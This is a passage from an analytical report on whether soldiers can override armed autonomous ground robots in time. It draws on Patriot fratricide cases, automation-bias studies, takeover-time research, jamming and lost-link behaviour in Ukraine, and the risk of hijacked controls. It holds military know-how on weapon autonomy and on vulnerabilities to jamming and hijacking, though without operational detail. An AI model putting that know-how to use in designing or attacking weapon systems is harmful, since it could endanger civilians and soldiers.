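Several things had gone wrong before that minute began. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered weapons from all over the world, which made them so broad that the descending Tornado met them. The aircraft's identification equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments didn't show. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace.

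The inquiry found that the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The crews had practised recognising generic threats but not identifying false alarms. US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

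The inquiry also thought that if the crew had held fire a little longer, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew only needed to wait, without steering anything or even working out what the object was. But if it had been a real anti-radiation missile, waiting might have killed them.

After the Tornado's loss, commanders had Patriot units put their launchers on standby. A battery could stay in automatic mode but couldn't fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. This was meant to give people time to check again before firing.

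On April 2, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their aircraft carrier from central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes how a Patriot battery mistook one of them for an Iraqi missile and reported it to a command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, a second battery made it too, and its crew decided they were the target. Each mistaken report made everyone else more confident.

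According to Hawley, the officer directing the batteries then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer only wanted to prepare, but either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. Because they were in that mode, the first available launcher fired. Hawley says that radar interference had created a false track and there was no ballistic missile. The interceptor's own seeker found the F/A-18 instead, and the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

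Accounts of the order differ. The Washington Post reported that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes Central Command's summary that the centre "ordered the targeted battery to launch status", which fits Hawley's version better. An Army board later decided that the officer had enough evidence after the launch to abort the attack, and recommended a reprimand. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight, and doubted that the launch crew knew for certain that they had shot at an F/A-18. Central Command said no disciplinary action was warranted.

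The squad's robots could have the same flaw. Suppose the junction robot has announced an attack while its gun is locked, and the squad leader unlocks the gun just to be ready. If the attack is still pending, the robot may fire immediately. Unlocking the gun should therefore cancel any pending attack, so the robot has to announce it again.

In a third incident, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired a missile at the battery. Nobody was hurt.

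### How much of this was the operators' fault

The crews had some reason to trust Patriot. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and judged eight of the engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the same 30 days. If the software had misclassified only one friendly flight in 10,000 as a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, and a crew that trusted every alarm would have been wrong almost a third of the time.

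Switching off the automatic mode wouldn't have been enough. Kahn and colleagues say that in some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the attack on the wrong track. Hawley's explanation is that an automated system with a badly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". He also says the Pentagon's requirement for "positive human control" often meant little more than having somebody at the controls.

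Ding (2024) argues in *Machine Failing* that people who focus on operators overlook earlier stages of the process. Contractors designed Patriot's software over many years and got serious feedback from soldiers only near the end, when it was expensive to change anything. Exercises had already shown that the identification equipment worked poorly, and the Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The Army began its own review as the "Patriot Vigilance Project", a study of whether operators were alert enough, and ended by warning against blaming them too much.

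Ding is mostly right about this, and Hawley makes the same complaint about how the Pentagon develops weapons. The operators accepted a wrong classification, but other people had decided how broad the criteria would be and what the crew would learn. The army in the example should therefore measure how long soldiers need to take over an early prototype, while it can still change the warning and the display.

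### What changed after 2003

The quickest and most drastic change came after the F/A-18's loss, when the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, unless it specifically authorised them. Patriot launched no more missiles in that war, and luckily no more ballistic missiles came. Hawley says the rule effectively took the system out of the fight, because ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for anyone to ask permission.

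The Defense Science Board recommended better identification equipment, better links between air defence systems, and more operator control supported by new software, displays and training. The British commander who reviewed the Tornado inquiry wanted every aircraft to check its identification signal with a controller after take-off and to have a cockpit warning for every kind of failure.

The Army added oversight to the decision to fire and taught crews how to question the computer's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Army had not substantially lengthened unit training, and that soldiers still left the job before they became really good at it. When testers departed from the script during trials of new software, operators still had incidents like those of 2003.

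### People also misread correct information

The US Navy took a different approach with the Aegis system on its warships and trained crews to rely more on their own judgment. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an Aegis ship, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The computer's data correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacking aircraft would. They decided to fire around four minutes after it appeared on radar.

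Ding traces part of this to the display. An engineer who had used similar systems in the Vietnam War wanted it to show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. The manufacturer left this out, so sailors had to compare altitudes from different moments in their heads or on paper. The ship was also fighting Iranian boats, so the crew might have made the same mistake with a better display. Still, a longer warning may not help soldiers if they have to spend the extra time doing calculations.

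In a newer case, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles over the Red Sea at American jets operating from the carrier Truman. One missile hit one of the jets, whose crew ejected, and the other missed. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that a Navy investigation found that the incident was entirely avoidable and that the ship's captain had "low situational awareness". The investigation also found a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. The captain had authority over the ship's weapons but didn't know enough about what was in the air, and an operator who has just taken over a robot could easily be in the same position.

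### When people change their minds because of a computer

Accidents show that automation bias can kill, but they don't show how common it is. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a survey experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Britain. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which part or all of the aircraft's distinguishing features were hidden and they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer.

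In most rounds, participants then got a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether it was right, and whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested. The other rounds had no recommendation and served as a control.

People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25% for people with some, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand.

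Two days of training could leave an operator in the squad near the top of that curve. Experience with the task also made a difference. People who got every practice round right switched after AI advice about 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right. But describing the AI as thoroughly tested rather than still in testing raised switching by only about 1.7 percentage points. Soldiers might similarly pay little attention to a manual's warning that the software is immature, so it would be better to let them see the software make mistakes in training.

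The experiment measures automation bias only indirectly, because the switching rate includes people who used the computer well by switching from a wrong answer to a right one, as well as those who switched by mistake. Few participants had a very strong background in AI, so the fall to 16% is less certain than the rise before it. The participants were also members of the public, and no lives were at risk if they misidentified an aircraft.

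Participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, but the squad's operator sees "launcher" on the screen before forming an opinion. The operator may therefore be more biased than the participants. A designer could copy the experiment by showing the picture first and the software's classification a second or two later, but this would use up some of the operator's already short warning time.

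### What drivers can and can't teach an army

Researchers have measured takeovers most often in cars that drive themselves but sometimes ask the driver for help. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of this research, found that average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. It also cites data from four manufacturers on 1,143 takeovers, with averages ranging from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds.

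Researchers usually measure takeover time only until the driver first responds, so a mean of 2.72 seconds doesn't establish that five seconds' warning from a robot is enough. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) separates this response time from the time the driver needs to finish braking, accelerating or changing lanes. It found that a fixed warning of seven seconds often didn't meet drivers' needs for safety and comfort, especially in complex conditions. For the squad, the first response would be picking up the gamepad, but the army needs to know when the gun stops pointing at the stretcher party. The contract should therefore limit the total time, including the time after the first response.

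Even the full time a driver needs to take over may not apply on a battlefield. A driver sits in the machine they are taking over, sees the road directly and supervises only one vehicle. They also usually know what a good outcome is, such as avoiding the truck ahead. The squad's operator supervises four robots through delayed pictures and has to decide whether the people in front of one of them are enemies. Fear and tiredness probably slow the operator further. But an army can train its operators much more than a car company trains its customers, and pressing a stop button is simpler than changing lanes. Takeover times in real cars can also differ substantially from those in simulators, so an army should be careful with simulator results for its own robots.

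Warnings are also useless if the operator has stopped responding to them. Kahn and colleagues describe the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016. The driver was watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel.

### Five seconds at the road junction

The squad's robots normally announce an attack ten seconds before they fire. Suppose the squad leader has cut the junction robot's warning to five seconds, because an enemy with a launcher could hit the squad's position within ten. The robot is set to fire unless the operator intervenes, and the operator is driving the field robot when the warning arrives. They need 2 seconds to notice it, 5 to understand the scene, 2 to take control and 1 to turn the gun away:

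2 + 5 + 2 + 1 = 10 seconds

| Seconds after the warning | Operator who tries to take manual control | Operator who uses a stop command |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Notices the warning | Notices the warning |
| 3 | Is studying the picture | Presses stop, and the gun locks |
| 5 | Is still studying the picture when the robot fires | Is studying the picture while the robot stays stopped |
| 7 | Recognises the stretcher | Recognises the stretcher |
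| 9 | Has control of the robot | Leaves the robot stopped |
| 10 | Turns the gun away, five seconds too late | Leaves the robot stopped |

The stop command works only because the operator presses it before understanding the scene. If they waited until they recognised the stretcher, they would press the button after 2 + 5 + 1 = 8 seconds, three seconds after the shot. A veto would come too late for the same reason.

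With such a short warning, the operator would have to learn to stop the robot first and look afterwards. Bainbridge suggested something similar for industrial plants, where operators can sometimes "buy time" with a response they have practised until it is automatic. But if the operator stops the junction robot at every warning, the robot in effect needs approval to fire, so the squad leader might as well choose that setting.

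Bainbridge thought that designers needed a reliable automatic response to failures that happen within a few seconds. If they couldn't build one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they shouldn't build the plant. By that standard, a robot that can't tell stretchers from launchers shouldn't fire at people after giving a soldier five seconds' warning, however good its manual controls are.

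Real operators would also not take exactly the same time on every occasion. Suppose the times above are medians, and that two thirds of actual times fall between about 0.7 and 1.5 times the median, with a longer tail of slow responses than of fast ones. A lognormal distribution with a spread of 0.4 has this shape, and it gives:

chance of acting in time = Φ(ln(warning / median time) / 0.4)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and Φ gives the share of a normal bell curve that lies below a value.

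| Warning | Immediate stop, median 3 seconds | Veto after understanding, median 8 seconds | Manual control, median 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 90% | 12% | 4% |
| 10 seconds | over 99% | 71% | 50% |
| 15 seconds | over 99% | 94% | 84% |
| 20 seconds | over 99% | 99% | 96% |

The spread of 0.4 is a guess, and an army would have to measure the real value. The table still shows why the army shouldn't set the warning time equal to the average takeover time. An operator who takes ten seconds on average would be too late about half the time with a ten-second warning.

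### Ways to give the operator more time

**A longer warning** is the simplest change. With 15 seconds, a typical operator could take manual control and have five seconds left to look around. But an attacker running at 4 metres per second would cover 60 metres in that time, compared with 20 metres in five seconds, and an attacker with a launcher might fire before the robot does. Alternatively, the robot could send an early alert when it detects people, before it has classified them as enemies or not. This would give the operator more time without delaying the shot, although at a busy junction most alerts would be for people who pose no threat.

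**Approval before firing** protects the stretcher party from a slow operator, because the robot can't shoot until the operator approves. But if the people really are enemies, the squad has to wait longer for the robot to fire. A typical operator would approve the attack after 2 + 5 + 1 = 8 seconds, three seconds later than the robot would have fired by itself. Operators may also still approve a mistaken attack because of automation bias.

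**Fewer robots per operator** means less searching and switching between robots. Suppose an operator who supervises only the junction robot notices the warning in 1 second and understands the scene in 2. A veto then takes 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 seconds and arrives in time. Manual control takes 1 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 6 seconds, which is still one second too late. Giving each of the four robots its own operator would leave only five of the nine soldiers for all other tasks, including guarding the operators.

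**A better display** could shorten the five seconds the operator spends understanding the scene. For example, it could replay the previous few seconds of video to show how the two people were carrying the object. If this cut the five seconds to three, a veto would take six seconds and manual control eight. Both would still miss a five-second deadline but would usually meet a ten-second one. But on a small screen, the replay would leave less room for the live picture, so the operator could miss the moment when somebody raises a weapon.

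The best option for the junction may be to make a stop command the first step of manual control. When the operator selects the robot, its gun locks and the countdown stops, so the operator can take as long as they need to understand the scene and drive. If the operator selects the robot one second after noticing the warning, the gun locks at three seconds, as it does with a separate stop button. But the gun also locks every time the operator looks through the robot's camera, which leaves the junction without an armed guard, so the operator needs a way to watch without taking over and a quick way to unlock the gun.

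## Planning for lost, jammed and hijacked control links

These takeover times apply only if the operator's command reaches the robot. Stop commands, vetoes and the picture the operator needs to make a decision all travel by radio. When the link fails, nobody can take over the robot, even if soldiers are supposed to be able to do so "at any time".

Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, account for this problem in a scoring system for cyber weapons. A weapon gets full marks for override only if a designated operator is continuously able to abort its actions, and half marks if aborting needs a channel that may be unavailable. A robot that depends on radio would therefore get half marks, however good its controller is. The scale is illustrative and has no legal force.

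### How a link breaks

Doubling the distance between a radio transmitter and receiver in open space cuts the received power to a quarter. Hills and buildings can block the signal completely, and a ground robot's antenna is so low that even a ditch may block it. Jorge Rivero, a retired Marine who drove a bomb-disposal robot in Afghanistan in 2013, writes for the Modern War Institute that his team's missions failed most often because they lost contact with the robot when buildings and ditches got in the way. The team leader then had to walk up to the bomb and disarm it by hand.

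A jammer broadcasts noise on the link's frequencies, and its effect depends on how strong that noise is at the receiver. Suppose a jammer as powerful as the operator's transmitter is 250 metres from the junction robot, half the operator's distance. On open ground, its noise is four times as strong at the robot as the operator's commands are. The operator's receiver is further from the jammer and picks up less of the noise. So the operator may still see the robot preparing to fire but be unable to get a stop command through to it.

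Russian forces jam in two main ways, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), a think-tank study based on dozens of interviews. Portable jammers protect a valuable vehicle or position out to about 200 or 300 metres, and much larger equipment disrupts signals over wide areas. Ukraine's own jammers also interfere with Ukrainian drones.

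Distance has become a bigger problem as the front has spread out. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) reports that many early ground robots had a control range of two to five kilometres, while supply and evacuation routes now run for 15 to 20. At a typical top speed of 15 km/h, a robot needs at least 80 minutes to cover 20 kilometres. In March 2026, however, a robot took 12 hours to fetch a casualty near Pokrovsk, about 12 kilometres each way. A drone hit the robot and it briefly lost contact, but the wounded soldier survived.

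There seems to be no public count of armed ground robots lost because contact failed. The available figures cover all causes and mostly concern robots that carry supplies or wounded people. Bidochko cites a manufacturer who said in late 2025 that one brigade was losing two to five ground robots a day. An officer quoted by the Lowy Institute said that in some conditions robots fail to reach their destination four times out of five, which he blamed on Russian drones and rough ground. After one risky evacuation, a soldier told CEPA, another think tank, that 95 out of 100 missions like it would fail.

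Rivero writes that Russian drones destroy most of the Ukrainian ground robots that are lost, but failed control links may contribute to some of those losses. If a robot loses its video link and stops in a crater, and a drone finds and destroys it an hour later, the unit will probably record a drone strike. An army that wants to know how many robots it loses because of link failures should record when it last had contact with each lost robot, as well as what destroyed it.

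### Cables, relays and satellites

A fibre-optic cable carries commands and video as light, so there is no radio signal to jam. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses now trail such a cable, up from about a fifth. Ground robots can use cables too, but vehicles, shellfire and the robot's own tracks can cut them. A cable would suit the squad's junction robot, which rarely moves and is only 500 metres from the cellar. The squad would have to hide the cable well, since anyone who found it could follow it to the operator.

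Relays pass a radio signal around an obstacle. A drone hovering above the village could probably reach both the cellar and all four robots, but its battery will run out and the enemy can shoot it down. If all four robots depend on the same relay, losing it cuts them all off.

Satellite links avoid most problems with hills and distance. Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, is the Ukrainian army's standard way to drive ground robots at a distance, according to Euromaidan Press' *As UGV adoption soars, Ukraine must write the playbook* (a UGV is an unmanned ground vehicle). The soldier who spoke to CEPA said that trees interfere with Starlink, and that heavy jamming can cut it off because a terminal needs GPS to locate itself. Since mid-2026, Russia has also fielded equipment that floods Starlink's frequencies, according to Bidochko. Even without interference, the connection often can't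 carry continuous video from a combat robot.

A satellite link also depends on whoever runs the satellites. On the night of October 14, 2026, Ukrainian units found that Starshield, the military version of Starlink, was cutting out on fast-moving drones. Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) reports that connections dropped at speeds from 72 to 161 km/h, depending on the unit and the machine. In AP's *What to know about Starshield and why its disruption rattled Ukraine’s forces* (2026), a regiment commander says the shutdown lasted only a day, but "we lost drones because communications were cut off".

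People still disagree about who was responsible for the restrictions. Militarnyi attributes them to a White House request. According to The Record's *Ukraine says Elon Musk's Starshield service restored after restrictions disrupted drone missions*, SpaceX chief executive Elon Musk said that the US military and ultimately the president decide any limits, while administration officials denied ordering them. A ground robot moving at 15 km/h would have been well below these speeds. But an army can't promise its soldiers control at any time if someone else owns its only link, which is why the Transatlantic Dialogue Center recommends alternatives to a single provider.

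The Record also reports that some drones lost contact for 10 to 20 seconds at a time. They kept flying, so the interruptions were often only a nuisance. A lost connection could be much worse for the squad's robots, because a robot that gives ten seconds' warning before an attack could issue the warning and fire before the operator's screen came back.

### Letting software finish the attack

Ukraine's other way of countering jamming is to shorten the time a drone needs its control link. CSIS describes VGI-9, a widely used targeting system for small attack drones. The pilot flies the drone to the area, finds a target on the video and locks on to it. Software then steers the drone into the target, even if the signal disappears. A portable jammer protects only 200 or 300 metres, and the pilot can lock on from farther away, so the drone no longer needs the link by the time it comes within the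 jammer's range.

CSIS estimates that around 10 to 20% of drone attacks succeed without such software and 70 to 80% succeed with it. At 12%, an army needs about eight drones on average for one hit, while at 75% it needs between one and two. The benefit is smaller for highly skilled pilots, who typically succeed 30 to 50% of the time by hand. The software also makes up for poor piloting, so jamming explains only part of the difference. The estimates date from early 2025, and some of the people CSIS interviewed sell the technology. A "hit" can also mean landing within a reasonable distance of the aiming point, which may be good enough against a tank but not when civilians are close by.

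A person still chooses the target, but can't call off the attack if the link is lost. CSIS reports that recognition software works at an average range of about one kilometre in combat. A drone flying at 100 km/h takes 36 seconds to cover that distance, long enough for a person to walk more than 50 metres or for an ambulance to stop beside the target. VGI-9's pilot can make small adjustments to the drone's path during that time, but only while the link holds.

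We can infer little from these hit rates about a tracked robot with a machine gun. In 2025, CSIS found that Ukrainian companies had barely explored autonomous navigation on the ground. Devdroid has since given its ground robots software that detects people, but according to the Lowy Institute, the software is meant to help operators find them. Bidochko quotes another manufacturer's estimate that at most 1% of the technological systems used in combat are truly autonomous.

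### What a robot should do without contact

Serhii Beskrestnov, then an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, says in Euromaidan Press' *Problem with Ukraine’s 25,000 combat robots isn’t hardware* that ground robots now either stop or enter an uncontrolled state when they lose their control channel. An army should decide in advance what a robot is programmed to do when contact breaks (its lost-link behaviour).

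The choice matters most for a robot that fires unless its operator intervenes. When the link breaks, the operator can no longer intervene, and the robot would fire as if the operator had chosen not to. It would then be operating without supervision, even though nobody had decided that it should.

**Halting** is the easiest behaviour to build and the easiest for nearby soldiers to predict, and a halted robot can't run anyone over. But the robot may halt in the middle of a road, where a drone can destroy it or the enemy can capture it. If a hill is blocking the signal, the link won't return while the robot stays there.

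**Returning** can save the robot and often restores contact within a few metres, because the robot heads back to where the link last worked. It has to find its way without GPS, which the enemy may also be jamming. Someone may have mined the route since the robot last used it, and a drone could follow the robot back to the squad. If all four robots return whenever they lose contact, the enemy can make them all leave their position with one jammer.

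**Holding fire but continuing to move** suits a robot that is carrying a wounded soldier, since stopping could kill the patient. VGI-9 has a similar cruise mode for drones, which keeps height, speed and direction constant through a jammed area. A ground robot that did this would soon drive into a ditch or a person, so it needs software to steer around obstacles. People who meet the robot also can't tell that its gun is locked, so civilians may run and enemy soldiers will shoot at it.

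**Finishing the assigned attack** prevents an enemy from escaping by switching on a jammer. There is a good case for it when a person has already picked the target and only seconds remain. The case is weaker for a machine gun, because an attack on a group of soldiers has no obvious end. The soldiers may surrender or medics may arrive while the operator can't tell the robot to stop. An army that allows this should limit it to one target and a few seconds, and should make the robot cease fire if it loses sight of the target or anyone else comes into view.

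A captured robot could **disable itself** to avoid helping the enemy. It could lock its gun and erase its radio codes. Some armies might prefer an explosive charge, which could kill civilians or the soldiers sent to recover the robot. If a short loss of contact is enough to set off the charge, the enemy can destroy the army's robots by jamming their radios.

An army can combine these behaviours according to how long the silence lasts. The junction robot might follow this schedule, again with illustrative times:

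| Time without contact | What the junction robot does |
|---|---|
| 1 second | Locks its gun, cancels any pending attack and tries its other channels |
| 30 seconds | Backs up along its own tracks for at most 50 metres, stopping if contact returns |
| 10 minutes | Stays where it is and keeps listening |
| 2 hours, or at once if someone opens its case | Erases its codes and keeps the gun locked until a soldier resets it by hand |

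Locking the gun after one second without a signal protects the stretcher party, but it also lets the enemy disarm the junction robot by jamming it. This is the best argument for letting a robot go on fighting alone. The argument may be strong enough for the field robot, which attacks only vehicles. But a lost ambulance would have no protection from that robot while the link was down, so the squad leader might let it fight alone for ten minutes rather than the whole night.

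At the junction and the footbridge, where civilians pass, the squad would do better to run cables to the robots and keep a soldier ready to cover each place if the cable breaks. This occupies soldiers whom the robots were meant to free. If the squad can't spare them, it should treat both places as undefended whenever the link is down, and plan its other positions accordingly.

### The chance that a takeover works

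A takeover needs a working link and an operator who can respond in time. Suppose the link works 90% of the time and the operator could respond in time on 60% of occasions. If the two are independent:

chance that a takeover works = 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54

So even with a fairly good link, the operator would fail to take over almost half the time. Adding a second link that also works 90% of the time, and fails independently of the first, would raise the chance that at least one works to 99%. The chance of a successful takeover would rise only to 59%, because the operator would still be too slow or too busy 40% of the time.

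Links and operators don't fail independently, however. An attack on the village might begin with jamming. Shells could then knock down antennas and the relay drone while several robots announce attacks at once and the operator is deciding whether to leave the cellar. The following numbers split the same averages between quiet periods and heavy fighting, and treat the link and the operator as independent within each:

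| | Share of the time | Link works | Operator can respond in time | Takeover works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet periods | 80% | 95% | 70% | 66.5% |
| Heavy fighting | 20% | 70% | 20% | 14% |
| Average | | 90% | 60% | 56% |

The average is slightly higher than 54%. This may seem odd, but when two failures happen together they ruin one takeover instead of two. The average is misleading because soldiers don't need takeovers equally often at all times. If three quarters of the robots' mistaken attacks happen during heavy fighting, the chance of being able to stop one by taking over is:

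0.25 × 66.5% + 0.75 × 14% ≈ 27%

That is half the original estimate. During heavy fighting, even a perfect link would raise the chance only from 14% to 20%. A robot that locks its gun when nobody responds would improve safety more.

A manufacturer could truthfully advertise 90% availability after testing the link on a quiet range, and rested operators in a separate trial could respond in time on 60% of occasions, but buyers could not learn the 14% from either result. The contract should require one trial that jams the link while the operator is busy with other robots, and should count completed takeovers. It should also record how long each interruption lasts, because a link that works 90% of the time may drop out for six seconds every minute or for six minutes every hour, and the robot needs different lost-link behaviour in each case.

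### Enemies who use the override

A channel that lets a soldier take over a robot may let an enemy do the same. Full manual control is the most dangerous kind to lose to a hijacker, who could fire the robot's machine gun at the squad.

Security researchers have already found this weakness in civilian robots. In September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in several walking robots, including humanoids, made by the Chinese company Unitree. The flaw let a person nearby take complete control of a robot, and one compromised robot could compromise others within radio range.

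The best-known military case is less clear. In December 2011, Iran displayed an American RQ-170 surveillance drone that appeared largely intact, and said its forces had taken control of it and brought it down. American officials said it had malfunctioned. Iran's possession of the drone doesn't prove that anyone hijacked it.

Removing the override, as some people suggest, would prevent hijacking only if the robot also accepted no new orders, maps or software while in use. Few commanders would want such a robot, and nobody could stop it if it began shooting at the wrong people. But the risk of hijacking is a good reason to leave out remote functions that an army doesn't need. If the field robot never has to be aimed by hand, for example, its radio shouldn't accept aiming commands.

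### Safeguards and the delay they add

The obvious safeguard is authentication, in which the robot checks that a command comes from an authorised controller. This check can take a few thousandths of a second, but verifying who is holding the controller takes longer. If entering a PIN at the moment of takeover adds four seconds to the typical ten, the operator's chance of taking manual control within a ten-second warning falls from 50% to about 20%, under the earlier assumptions about reaction times.

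VGI-9 avoids most of this delay by requiring its PIN before each mission. An enemy who captures the drone can't use its targeting without the PIN. The squad's operator could log in at the start of a watch, but if the enemy then captured the cellar, they would have a controller already logged in to four armed robots. The login should expire after an hour or so, and another soldier should be able to cancel it from elsewhere.

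Authentication can also shut out the rightful user. The Record reports that Russian forces had been putting Starlink terminals on attack drones, and that SpaceX acted to stop them earlier in 2026. According to Militarnyi, the restrictions cut off terminals moving faster than about 70 km/h, but Ukraine's forces had special accounts that were exempt. In October the exempt accounts hit speed limits too. Whatever the cause, the Ukrainians lost contact with their own drones. An army should therefore test how often its safeguards reject a real soldier, as well as how often they stop an impostor.

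A separate stop-only channel makes both kinds of error less harmful. It carries one short message, so it can use a slow, robust signal that is harder to jam than video. It has no commands for steering or firing, so an enemy who broke into it could still stop the footbridge robot and cross, but couldn't use the robot to shoot anyone. The channel should therefore authenticate the operator automatically, without asking for a PIN.

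Unlocking the gun should require a slower check than locking it, such as a PIN or a second person's confirmation, because an unlocked gun can kill somebody. The delay would endanger the squad if an attacker appeared while the gun was locked, so the army would have to decide for each location whether four extra seconds were acceptable.

A physical switch that cuts power to the gun works without a control link, and nobody can hack it from a distance. It helps a soldier standing behind the junction robot but not the operator in the cellar, who would need several minutes to run 500 metres under fire. Switches can also trip by accident. Ukrainian soldiers complained to Euromaidan Press that driving could trip a safety cutoff on some ground robots, particularly foreign-made ones. The army should test the switch on rough ground and place it where a soldier can reach it without stepping in front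 of the gun.

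## Testing whether human overrides reduce errors

Letting an operator override a squad's robots could lead to more mistakes than having no operator, even with good controllers, long warnings and a link that is hard to jam. The operator can cancel right attacks as well as wrong ones, and any robot good enough to field makes far more right decisions than wrong ones.

### Counting the errors

Suppose a robot makes 1,000 decisions about whether to attack and gets 20 of them wrong. Its operator corrects 12 of the 20, which leaves 8. The operator also wrongly overrides some of the 980 correct decisions:

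errors with an operator = 8 + 980 × rate of wrong overrides

If the operator wrongly overrides 1% of the robot's 980 correct decisions, that adds about 10 errors. Because the operator also corrects 12 errors, the total falls from 20 to about 18. At 3%, the operator adds about 29 errors, and the total rises to about 37. The wrong overrides cancel out the corrections at a rate of 12 / 980, or about 1.2%.

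The robot's correct decisions outnumber its wrong ones by 49 to 1, so the operator has to be at least 49 times as likely to override a wrong decision as a correct one. This standard gets more demanding as the robot improves. The table assumes that the operator always corrects 60% of the errors.

| Robot's errors in 1,000 decisions | Errors the operator corrects | Break-even rate of wrong overrides |
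|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 6.7% |
| 20 | 12 | 1.2% |
| 5 | 3 | 0.3% |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.06% |

An operator who wrongly overrides 1% of correct decisions makes the worst robot in this table much more accurate but the two best ones less accurate. A software update could therefore make a useful operator harmful even if the operator's behavior stays the same, so an army should repeat its tests after each major update.

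### Weighting the errors

So far every error has counted the same, which is plainly wrong for a robot with a machine gun. If the operator lets a wrongful attack through, the robot kills the stretcher party, whereas cancelling a lawful attack means that an enemy soldier gets away or the squad has to deal with them some other way.

Suppose all 20 of the robot's errors are attacks on civilians, and the 980 correct decisions are lawful attacks. If the operator wrongly overrides 3% of the correct decisions, he or she prevents 12 wrongful attacks but also cancels about 29 lawful ones. That is still worthwhile if a wrongful attack is at least two and a half times as bad as a cancelled lawful one. Most people would put the ratio much higher, but it depends on what the enemy does next. If one cancelled attack in ten leads to the death of a soldier, and each wrongful attack kills one civilian, then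 a wrongful attack is ten times as bad, counting lives equally. The operator could then wrongly cancel up to 12% of lawful attacks before doing more harm than good.

The weights matter even more in a comparison between a veto and manual control. With manual control, the operator can rescue some of the lawful attacks by looking again, but can also shoot the wrong person. Suppose the operator takes over in the same 41 cases, rescues half of the 29 lawful attacks, and shoots a civilian in one takeover out of 20. With a wrongful attack counting 50 times as much as a cancelled lawful one, the results are:

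| | Wrongful attacks | Lawful attacks cancelled | Total errors | Weighted harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No operator | 20 | 0 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Veto, 1% wrong overrides | 8 | 10 | 18 | 410 |
| Veto, 3% wrong overrides | 8 | 29 | 37 | 429 |
| Manual control, 3% wrong overrides | 10 | 15 | 25 | 518 |

If 3% of overrides are wrong, manual control produces fewer errors than the veto but does more harm. To do as little harm as the veto, the operator would have to shoot the wrong person in fewer than about one takeover in 140. This favours overrides that can only stop a shot, unless soldiers can shoot very accurately through a robot's camera. The comparison leaves out enemies the software never noticed, and manual control is the only override that helps against them. An army that expects many such enemies may reasonably accept the extra risk.

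### What experiments with people and AI have found

All of these rates are invented, and nobody seems to have published real ones for armed ground robots. However, hundreds of experiments have tested people working with AI on other tasks. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 of them, published between January 2020 and June 2023, in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* People with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, a difference measured in standard deviations), but worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = -0.23).

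The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI outperformed people, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = -0.54). Two tasks from one of the experiments illustrate the difference:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% correct | 55% correct | 69% correct |
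| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% correct | 81% correct | 90% correct |

Giving people the final say over a computer would have raised the number of errors from 270 to 310 in 1,000 hotel reviews, but cut it from 270 to 100 in 1,000 bird pictures. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to trust the computer.

More than 95% of the systems studied had a person make the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as a soldier would with a robot that waits for approval. An army therefore needs to know whether its soldiers are better than the software at telling a stretcher from a launcher on a thermal camera. It shouldn't assume they are, because image recognition has improved a great deal since 2023.

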